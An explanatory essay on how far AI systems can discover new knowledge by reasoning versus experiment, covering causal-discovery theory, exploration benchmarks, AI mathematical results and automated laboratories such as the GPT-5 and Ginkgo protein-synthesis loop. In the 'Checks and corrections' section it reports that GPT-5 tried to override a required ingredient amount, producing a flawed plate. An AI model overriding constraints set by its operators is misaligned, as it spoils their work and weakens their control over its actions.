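Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. If each experiment sets one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case all of them are necessary, even if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 64 variables, seven such experiments are enough, compared with 63 when each experiment sets only one variable.

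The saving comes from splitting the variables differently each time. Each variable gets a number from 0 to 63, written with six binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the randomised variable directly affects the other, the two will be associated in that experiment. If they are not, either there is no link or the link runs the other way. In the seventh "experiment", all 64 variables are observed and none is set. This shows whether the pair is linked at all, which distinguishes the two cases.

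Few laboratories could randomise 32 variables at once. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for smaller experiments, which gives a total of 19 experiments if each can randomise at most eight variables.

These results hold only if there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no distortion from the way the data were selected. Each experiment must also be large enough to show exactly which variables are independent, so one experiment might require thousands of measurements. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that even if there may be hidden common causes, 64 experiments on single variables would be enough, or 12 experiments that each act on many variables at once.

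The figures are also for the worst case, in which every variable is linked to every other. When some links are missing, observation alone can reveal the direction of others. For instance, a flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated across all cars, but they are related among cars that won't start, because a car in that group with a good battery is more likely to have a broken starter. When two independent variables become related like this, they usually share an effect. Existing knowledge reduces the number of experiments further, so an AI system that had read what biologists know about a set of genes might need far fewer than the formula gives.

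### What choosing the questions saves

Choosing well reduces the number of measurements needed as well as the number of experiments, as in the earlier search for a toxic dose, where the learner kept halving the range. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta gives the general rule in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Finding a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes on the order of 1/ε random points, but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For ε = 0.001, as in that search, that means about a thousand random points or ten chosen ones, and for ε = 0.000001, about a million or 20. Random sampling needs more points because most of them fall far from the threshold, where the learner could already have predicted the result.

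Other problems can't be shortened this way. Suppose a drug works only within a range one milligram wide, somewhere between 0 and 1 gram. A test at 500 milligrams will almost certainly find no effect, and the result won't show whether to go higher or lower. The learner has to try one dose after another, and would need about 500 tests for an even chance of finding one that works. It could then find the edges of the range by repeated halving. An AI system that is very good at choosing experiments may therefore refine a known effect quickly but still take a long time to find a rare one.

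Choosing which molecules to test also helps less when even the best possible rule makes errors. Suppose the best rule for sorting toxic from safe molecules is wrong 10% of the time, and a learner wants an error rate within one percentage point of that. The formulas in Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* imply that choosing the molecules would cut the number of tests about tenfold, far less than in the threshold example.

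A learner can even do worse by choosing which cases to ask about. Dasgupta describes one that always asks about the case nearest its current dividing line. If its first few random examples miss a small group that breaks the pattern, it may never ask about that group. It then settles on a rule that is wrong 5% of the time, although an available rule is wrong half as often, and asking more questions does not help. Better methods keep every rule that still fits the data and ask about cases where those rules give different answers.

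These savings do not always require an intervention, since a learner can also choose which stored blood samples to test.

### Using noise and simplicity to find the cause

People who expect a lot from reasoning can reply that good assumptions are often available. One is that an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is the same number, with 1 added if a coin lands heads. Whatever the roll, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1. In the other direction, the uncertainty varies. If Y is 4, the roll was 3 or 4, but if Y is 7, the roll must have been 6. So Y is a function of X plus independent noise, but X is not a function of Y plus independent noise. Anyone who makes this assumption can conclude from the numbers alone that X causes Y.

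The method fails for the weather equations above, because a straight-line relationship with bell-curve noise fits equally well in both directions, but it works for most other combinations of relationship and noise. Mooij and colleagues call the underlying assumption a special case of Occam's razor. In the dice example, Y could still cause X, but only if the noise shrank at both ends of the range in exactly the right way.

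To test methods for inferring causal direction, researchers collected 100 pairs of real measurements whose causal direction was already known. One of the best methods was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, where guessing would score 50%. Newer methods do better. *FoundCause* (2026), which uses a single pre-trained model for many causal problems, gets 76.5% of 102 pairs right.

Published scores are hard to compare because some methods skip the difficult pairs. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) reran several methods under the same rules and required an answer for every pair. One method's score fell from the published 82% to 77%. Stienstra's own method, which only checks in which direction an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the data more, scored 75%.

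Many of the pairs may contain too little information to show which variable causes the other. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), a statistical test could not determine the direction for more than 60 of 98 pairs, and was right about 70% of the time on the rest. That accuracy is high enough to help choose which experiment to run first, but too low for a doctor to prescribe a drug based on it.

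These methods also help least with hidden causes, which are the main concern in medicine. Doctors usually know the direction already, since recovering in June cannot have caused someone to take a drug in May. The tests on real pairs mostly leave out hidden causes, but Stienstra simulated 500 pairs with a direct link and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. The compression method found the right direction for 89% of the direct links. For the other pairs, where neither variable caused the other, it still picked a direction, essentially at random. Its scores for those pairs were usually much weaker, which gives some warning.

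### Experiments that nobody planned

Another reply is that events sometimes create the comparison an experimenter would have set up. In 1854 two companies piped water to houses in the same streets of south London. One had recently moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow counted cholera deaths and found that the number per house was more than eight times as high among houses supplied by the other company. Genes provide similar cases, because a child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random.

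An AI system could search the record for thousands of these natural experiments that nobody has noticed. It might not need labels showing which data came from interventions. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a neural network learned causal relations from data that included unlabeled interventions.

Natural experiments still require an assumption. Snow had to assume that the two companies' customers did not differ in some other way that affected their risk of cholera. This was plausible because both companies supplied rich and poor households on the same street. Natural experiments are also limited to changes that have happened.

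### Learning from other people's experiments

The record also contains the results of many planned experiments, which matters for Pearl's argument about the limits of observed data in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop's sales figures, for instance, cannot show what will happen if it changes its prices, because customers may react to the change. In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, Pearl concludes that a system that only fits observed data stays at the lowest layer of his causal hierarchy, whatever it tries to optimise.

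Lampinen and colleagues reply that a language model's training data include the results of interventions. They are right, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not by itself rule out a language model learning about the effects of interventions.

After the five-variable test described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues ran one with ten variables. Only five of the variables mattered at a time, and a cue marked them. A system trained only to imitate an expert learned to experiment on exactly the marked variables, even in combinations it had never seen. The systems in this 2023 work were far weaker than today's.

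They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could still choose suitable experiments and use the results when the third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

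In another test, explanations supplied causal information that the data lacked. Every rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the systems could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Systems that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a language model to choose interventions, on the grounds that scientific text already reflects real causes because its writers understood them. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn causes much as experimenters do, by comparing many contexts to see which changes make a difference. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the contexts vary according to what people chose to write. For example, a model trained on medical articles from the 1990s would have learned that hormone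 therapy protects women's hearts, a claim that later randomized trials did not support.

A model may also fail to make good use of the experiments in its training data, even when they contain the information the theorem shows it needs. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes artificial worlds in which two variables are negatively correlated although raising one also raises the other. The researchers increased the share of interventional data in a language model's training from none to all of it in six steps, expecting the model to get better at telling the direction of the effect. Its accuracy was 50% with no interventional data, fell as low as 20% at intermediate shares, and was 40% with only interventional data.

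### When someone has to run another experiment

Past experiments answer new questions only when combined with assumptions. Suppose doctors have tested ten drugs, each in its own trial. They could give a patient one or more of these drugs in 1,023 ways, so 1,013 combinations remain untested. The ten trials are enough to predict the effects of every combination if the drugs' effects simply add up. But if the drugs interact, a combination may be harmless or deadly, and doctors cannot tell which from the ten trials.

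Whether an experiment is necessary depends on the question and on which assumptions people will accept. Engineers can calculate what an untried engine burn will do to a spacecraft because they trust Newton's laws, which centuries of observation and experiment support. Doctors have no comparable laws for how ten drugs interact in a human body. A better theory of the body might one day let an AI system calculate most of these interactions, but until people have good reason to trust such a theory, somebody will have to test the combinations.

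## What tests of AI systems show about exploring and thinking

The theorems about what data can settle apply to any learner, but they don't show how well today's AI systems explore or how much they can work out by thinking alone. Researchers have studied these questions mainly in artificial worlds, where they know every hidden rule and can check every answer.

### Two worlds with a misleading manual

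Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplorationBench*, built two worlds of this kind. The first is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules for an AI system to discover. Its manual describes how an ordinary language would behave, which is often wrong here. According to the manual, for example, positions in a list start from zero, but the command that fetches an item counts from one. The language also alters the whole numbers a programmer types. It compares each number's binary digits with those of 27 and puts a 1 wherever they differ, so a program that should print 100 prints 127:

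100 = 1100100

27 = 0011011

result = 1111111 = 127

The second world is a formal proof system in which the researchers altered 24 rules of inference. One altered rule lets a proof cite each premise only once. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from the premise "p and not p" because it is a contradiction. Here, a proof would have to cite the premise twice to reach the contradiction, once for p and once for not p, so a theorem that is easy to prove in ordinary logic may have no proof. The test includes some problems with no proof, and a system gets credit for them only if it declines to give one.

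Ten leading AI systems read the manuals and a few worked examples, then had four rounds to explore. In each round, a system could submit up to 12 programs or proofs, called probes, and read the results. After each round, it lost access to the world and answered 70 new problems, three times each. Each system went through the whole process three times in each world.

Before exploring, no system solved more than 15.7% of the programming problems in any run. After four rounds of exploring, the best run, by Claude Opus 5, solved 89.0%, and seven of the ten systems passed 60% in their best runs. When the systems were given the same number of extra turns without seeing any results, their runs ended between 0.5% and 11.0%. In one of those runs, Kimi K3 had worked out 16 of the 31 rules from the worked examples, but after four rounds of further thought it could state only one.

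The design partly explains this gap. Zhang and colleagues chose rules that contradict both the manual and what the systems learned in training, so that no system could succeed by remembering. A system couldn't work out from a wrong manual that the language combines numbers with 27, however long it thought. The result confirms that reasoning can't recover arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show how much a system could work out from a record that is mostly right, as scientific textbooks are. In the logic world, where much of ordinary logic still held, systems solved between a third and a half of the problems before exploring. Extra thinking without feedback raised some scores there by up to 13.3 points and lowered others by up to 14.3.

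### What choosing the probes adds

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system learns more when it chooses its own experiments. They had each system replay the experiments from its best run, reading every result but not choosing what to try next. They also gave all ten systems one fixed sequence of experiments, generated from templates. In the programming world, the median score was 67.4% when systems chose their own experiments, 41.2% when they replayed their best run and 5.7% with the fixed sequence. Because the replay gave each system the same evidence as its original run, the researchers conclude that designing the experiments helps in itself.

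That conclusion needs some caution, because the 67.4% takes the best of each system's three runs, whereas each system had only one scored replay. Averaging each system's three runs instead gives a median of 43.0%, hardly better than the replay. However, the replays had the benefit of probes from the best run. A single replay is also an unreliable measure, since one system scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7% when the researchers repeated its replay.

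The advantage of well-chosen probes over the fixed sequence is much clearer. In its first round, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that fetched several items and a section from a short list, and none of the values it got back matched the manual. That probe exposed two rules about positions, both of which matter in 51 of the 70 problems. By the end of the round, the model's score had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%.

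In the logic world, systems did equally well whether they chose their probes or replayed them, and both approaches beat the fixed sequence. Being able to read the rules helped most. Systems with the complete rule set scored 96 to 100%, while the best explorer reached 81.0%. If someone has already found the rules and written them down correctly, a system may have nothing to gain by finding them again.

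In the programming world, by contrast, seven of the ten systems did better in their best exploring run than when they only read the correct rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.1% after exploring and 69.5% after reading. Systems that explored first and then read the rules usually did better than those that only read them, by a median of 14.5 points. Exploring seems to have given them practice in using the rules as well as a way to find them. So a system might benefit from running experiments even when the facts are already recorded, though this kind of practice needs only a computer.

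Exploration was also unreliable. Two of Kimi K3's runs ended at 79.0% and 5.7% after about the same number of probes. In the worse run, it could correctly state 22 of the 31 rules, but it had lost track of one that almost every problem needs. Inside a function, the language combines numbers with 53 instead of 27. When the system needed the number 0 to fetch the last item in a list, it typed 27, which becomes 0 outside a function but 46 inside one, and the program failed. Across all the systems, when a system had correctly stated every rule a problem needed, it solved the problem only 73.4% of the time. Someone who read only the system's summary of what it had learned would have overestimated what it could do.

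These worlds leave out several difficulties of real laboratory work. The same probe always gives the same result, a failed program costs nothing and harms nobody, and an investigation takes only four rounds. Both worlds are also computer programs, so exploring them is a calculation, like checking a proof in Lean.

### Hidden laws in noisy data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, came closer to real science. They collected 118 problems from six scientific disciplines, each with real data and published formulas to describe them. Each problem has two versions. In the first, an AI system gets a fixed set of real data and tries to find a better formula. In the second, it starts with no data and queries a simulator that follows a hidden law. This law is a published formula with a new modification, such as an extra term for how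 earthquake shaking fades with distance. The simulator adds noise modelled on the real measurements and limits the number of queries.

The version with fixed data gives some support to the view that the record contains more than people have learned from it. For 46 of the problems, none of the fourteen models could reproduce the best published formula from a description of the variables. On those problems, GPT-6 succeeded 59% of the time in finding a formula that predicted unseen data better than the published one.

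But a formula can fit the data well and still be scientifically invalid. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the model with the better fit also had the more scientifically valid formula in only 53.6% of cases, little better than chance. A system that picks theories by how well they fit existing data therefore needs another check, such as established scientific knowledge or a new experiment.

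With the simulator, GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the worlds, and the weakest model recovered it in none. Memory helped the models find the familiar part of a law but not the new part. On problems where every model could recite the published formula, the models recovered it 92% of the time, compared with 61% where none could. They recovered the complete hidden law 12 to 13% of the time in both groups. For instance, all fourteen models found the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, but none found the change the researchers had made to it.

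These tests show that some models can find rules that aren't in their training data when they can make queries, even with noise and a limited number of queries. They can't show whether exploring works better than thinking, because the two versions have different goals. The hidden laws are also still small changes to known ones. NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark, also alters known laws, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2.

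*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes tests of a system called Albert. In one simulation, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy. It lost points for each attempt and had to decide when to stop. Albert also explored five virtual worlds with unfamiliar laws of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causation. ARIA found that the models running Albert had improved sharply within six months, but unevenly across the worlds. Giving Albert more elaborate software, such as a long-term memory for strategies, hardly helped.

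When experiments take a lot of resources, a system also has to judge whether it needs one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built an AI research agent that first checks whether it can tell from earlier results if an idea is worth pursuing. If it can't, it runs a small pilot experiment before deciding whether to run a full one. On 25 topics in machine learning, the agent scored 0.674 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for the best competing system, and used 11.4% less text. The test covered only software research, but it suggests that thinking about old results and running new experiments work best together.

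### Mathematics without a laboratory

The strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond recorded knowledge by thinking alone comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. A hundred points in a ten-by-ten square grid, with neighbors one unit apart, give 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

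Another result concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

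In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that other problems are hard. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, where each of n statements must be made true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the statements. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that the number of steps grows exponentially with n for every method. Lance Fortnow (2026) says in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

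Each of these results was new knowledge, and none required measurements outside a computer. They are strong evidence that a system without access to the outside world need not stay close to what people already know.

Mathematics is unusual, though, because people can check ideas easily and exactly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast it with medicine. A system can check a candidate solution in mathematics with very little effort, often as soon as it has produced one, so it can generate huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question. Software has also made checking in mathematics much faster. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, write that programs can now catch errors in proofs that would once have taken people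 months to find.

A test's accuracy matters as much as its speed. Suppose a system produces 10,000 ideas and only one is right. A proof checker rejects every faulty proof and accepts the correct one. A laboratory test that passes 5% of bad ideas would let through about 500 of them, and researchers would have to run more tests to separate the right idea from the rest. If the system produced more ideas, researchers would only get more false leads.

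Mathematicians also have the advantage that their basic rules are already written down, as they were for the systems that could read the rules of the logic world. Physicists and biologists don't have a complete list of nature's rules, and a proof can't supply one. Mathematicians can calculate Mercury's orbit from Newton's theory or Einstein's, but astronomers have to observe the planet to find out which orbit it follows.

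### A system that knows only what people knew in 1911

Physics would be a harder test of reasoning than mathematics, because the system would have to find the rules itself. Demis Hassabis proposed his general relativity test, with its 1911 cutoff, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Several teams have since trained models on old texts. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"), summarises a *Nature* account of these efforts.

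Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and described to it physical effects that could already be observed then. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, one of the starting points of general relativity, but it did not produce the theory.

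Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained the largest of these models, talkie, on English texts from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn from a few examples to program in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. This success is modest, but the model took the idea of undoing an operation from the old texts and applied it to something they never mention.

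It is hard to keep later knowledge out of such a model. Talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some of its texts were misdated or contained footnotes added later. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with a model whose texts end in 1913. They removed library stamps and editors' notes, and taught the model to answer questions using almost only words from the old documents. Even so, they say it is hard to remove every trace of later knowledge.

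These models are also weak. On a test of harder school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the 1913 model scored 27.9%, talkie 35.6% and a small modern model 51.6%, though some questions unfairly depend on science later than the older models' training text. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the first version of ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than the current ones but still far behind the systems that refuted Erdős's conjecture. With current training methods, there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a system as capable as today's best and give it Hassabis's test.

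Researchers could instead give a modern system the evidence from 1911 in disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this approach on a mid-sized OpenAI model, which had to pick the real reinterpretation from two possible explanations of some scientific evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see which episode in the history of science the evidence came from. When the researchers disguised the names, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. The exception was special relativity, which the model still got right every time because it recognised the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) even with the symbols renamed. General relativity, the subject of Hassabis's test, was not among the episodes, but a system might recognise its equations in the same way.

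Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that a language model could pass the test. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he divides discovery into finding patterns in data, working out what follows from premises, and proposing new premises to explain observations. He thinks language models do the first well and are quickly mastering the second, but have no mechanism for the third. He argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns. Zahavy proposes giving a system a realistic internal simulation of the physical world to reason with, which would not require it to run experiments.

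An experiment from July 2026 supports the earlier doubt about whether a system trained on Brahe's journal would find Kepler's laws, though it tested only one model and one way of training it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues showed an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each system instead of a single law for all of them. According to 张, Mullainathan also regards the refutation of Erdős's conjecture as real conceptual progress, because the system introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though it built them from ideas already in the mathematical literature.

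If a system passed the 1911 test, it would be strong evidence that reasoning from the same record can get much further than people have. But the system itself would have to prefer general relativity for good reasons, such as its match with Mercury's orbit. If it proposed a thousand theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would deserve much of the credit. Einstein had already published some of the main ideas by 1911, including that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and that gravity should bend light. A system that knew this would be finishing the theory rather than originating it, so a cutoff of 1906 would be a better test of Zahavy's claim.

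One famous success could also be luck. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) suggest having a committee of experts secretly choose a past scientific breakthrough and prepare a dataset of everything people knew before it, so that developers can't design their system around the answer. Repeating the test with several breakthroughs would show how often reasoning works and how often it leads to a convincing mistake.

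Failure would be harder to interpret. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915 without needing a new experiment, so the knowledge recorded by 1911 was enough for at least one person to work it out. If an AI system failed with the same record, it would probably be because it reasoned badly or had read too little, not because it needed to run experiments.

Tests would better show when experiments are necessary if they included discoveries that began with a surprise in the laboratory. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance suddenly disappeared. Physicists had disagreed about whether resistance would fall, level off or rise at such temperatures, and none had predicted this. To predict it from the record of 1910, a system would have had to invent quantum mechanics and then work out how electrons behave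 together in a cold metal. Even knowing that the effect existed, physicists took until 1957 to explain it.

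## What automated laboratories have done, and what people still do in them

Kamerlingh Onnes could make his discovery because he had the only laboratory in the world that could liquefy helium. An AI system would also need a laboratory to find something so unexpected, whether robots or people did the work in it. Engineers have connected software to laboratory robots for more than twenty years, and in 2026 several teams had language models choose the experiments.

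### Design, make, test, analyse

Most automated laboratories repeat four steps: design, make, test and analyse. Chemists who want a brighter dye, for example, choose some molecules to try. They then mix and heat the ingredients, measure how brightly each product glows, and use the measurements to decide what to try next. In an automated laboratory, software often designs the experiments and analyses the results, while robots measure out liquids and carry samples between instruments. People usually prepare the ingredients, load the machines and repair them.

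In a closed loop, software uses each result to choose the next experiment without a person deciding in between. A loop may be closed for only one kind of decision. For example, software can choose every new mixture while people still decide which ingredients are available, what the instruments measure and when to stop.

An early example was Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues described in *The automation of science* (2009). Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible. Adam's software proposed genes based on a model of yeast's chemistry. To test a hypothesis, the robot grew yeast that lacked the gene, fed it various chemicals and measured its growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the researchers confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Adam chose the experiments that produced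 this new knowledge, but people had written the model, and every hypothesis had the form "this gene produces that enzyme".

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its software adapts published recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and another program identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days.

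Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. The targets were ordered crystals, in which each kind of metal atom has its own place. In many of the products, different metals were probably scattered at random over the same places, and chemists already knew those disordered materials. The A-Lab team accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but said its aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had worked well enough, and the dispute was about the analysis. Mistakes in analysis are especially harmful in a closed loop, because the system stops working on a target once its software records a success.

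### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

Adam and A-Lab relied on software written for their own kind of experiment. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a loop in which GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, designed the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make protein more cheaply without living cells (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). In this method, biologists break open bacteria, keep an extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict.

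The test protein glows green, which makes its yield easy to measure. GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 different mixtures. Robots in Boston dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then read the results, wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

| Round | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had only its training to go on | Starting point |
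| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 | Cheaper mixtures, similar yields |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, which GPT-5 had suggested | Cheaper mixtures, higher yields |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, the record-holders' paper, more detailed data, better DNA and better extract | A large improvement in both |
| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 | Further improvement in both |
| 6 | 128 | A new way of selecting designs | Similar costs, much higher yields |

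These six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months.

The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues had published in August 2025. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the number of grams it produces:

previous record: $1,676 / 2.4 = $698

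new recipe: about $1,283 / 3.04 = $422

A litre therefore became about 23% cheaper and produced 27% more protein. More than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less extract and DNA, which had made up over 90% of the cost. The new recipe is 25% extract instead of 30%, and contains little more than half as much DNA. GPT-5 probably did not discover this part of the saving, because these lower amounts were standard in the laboratory's protocol. If the yield had stayed the same, they alone would have brought the cost down to about $560. But less extract would normally produce less protein, so GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients may have helped to make this saving possible.

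The record also depended on manual work. In the robots' plates, each mixture sits in a tiny well that gets little oxygen, and the cheapest recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre. It produced 3.04 grams per litre when people tested it by hand in larger tubes, as the previous record-holders had done. Another of GPT-5's recipes suited the robots better, producing 0.72 grams per litre in their plates, nearly three times the previous record-holders' figure. It cost $430 a gram in tubes.

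The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the study's limitations significant. One is that GPT-5 optimised the recipe for a single protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, only six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

### Checks and corrections

Before the robots ran a plate, a program checked that GPT-5's design had the right layout, included enough copies and controls, and used permitted amounts of ingredients that were in stock. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail these checks.

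The researchers found only two badly flawed plates among the 480 they ran. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. The researchers changed the program to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. The wells received only two of the ingredients GPT-5 had listed, both sugars, and made no protein.

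The program checked whether the robots could carry out a design, but not whether the design was good. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the designs in advance. Some of the best recipes came from low-scoring designs, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scoring. This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's warning about judging ideas before testing them, although human experts might have judged better.

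Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions the robots followed to carry out a design. They also grew the bacteria, prepared the extract and corrected problems in the chemistry. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. The staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and people bought the ones they could find.

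Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, compares the laboratory to a Waymo self-driving car. In Scientific American's explanation, researchers set the objective and the AI does the driving. But the paper's list of contributors credits eight people with preparing and loading materials and doing the manual experiments, and another six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also states that laboratory work still needs experienced operators to handle its practical details.

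### New data or old papers

The study does not show how much of the gain came from experiments and how much from the literature. Costs fell in the second and third rounds, before GPT-5 had seen the record-holders' paper, so new data probably helped. But the largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 the paper, internet access and better tools, and also improved the DNA and the extract. Any of these changes could have contributed.

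GPT-5 came up with some of its good ideas without the paper. It had already identified one group of expensive ingredients as accounting for much of the cost, and had suggested cheaper substitutes that were also important in the record-holders' recipe. That insight came from its training, perhaps with help from the early results. But all six of the best recipes contain nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3 that the record-holders had also used and that was missing from GPT-5's own list of suggested additions.

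The fifth round provides the clearest evidence for the value of new data. GPT-5 already had the paper and the tools, and the researchers used much the same method as in the fourth round, yet costs fell and yields rose again. To measure separately how much the paper and the results contributed, the researchers could have given one copy of GPT-5 the paper without any results and another the results without the paper.

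Even 36,000 experiments can leave doubt about causes. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap chemical that occurs in cells, typically produced nearly twice as much protein as mixtures without it. But GPT-5 did not choose at random which mixtures contained spermidine, so other ingredients may explain some or all of the difference. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations, including the one about spermidine, as plausible but in need of further experiments.

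### Protein designs that needed a test

GPT-5 chose amounts of known ingredients. Newer models have designed proteins that did not exist before, mostly small ones, called binders, that are meant to stick to a particular target protein, as many drugs do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed with the models bound to all five targets the company chose. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the details. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the chemical sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate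 tests. OpenAI's models did much better at altering proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions still bound.

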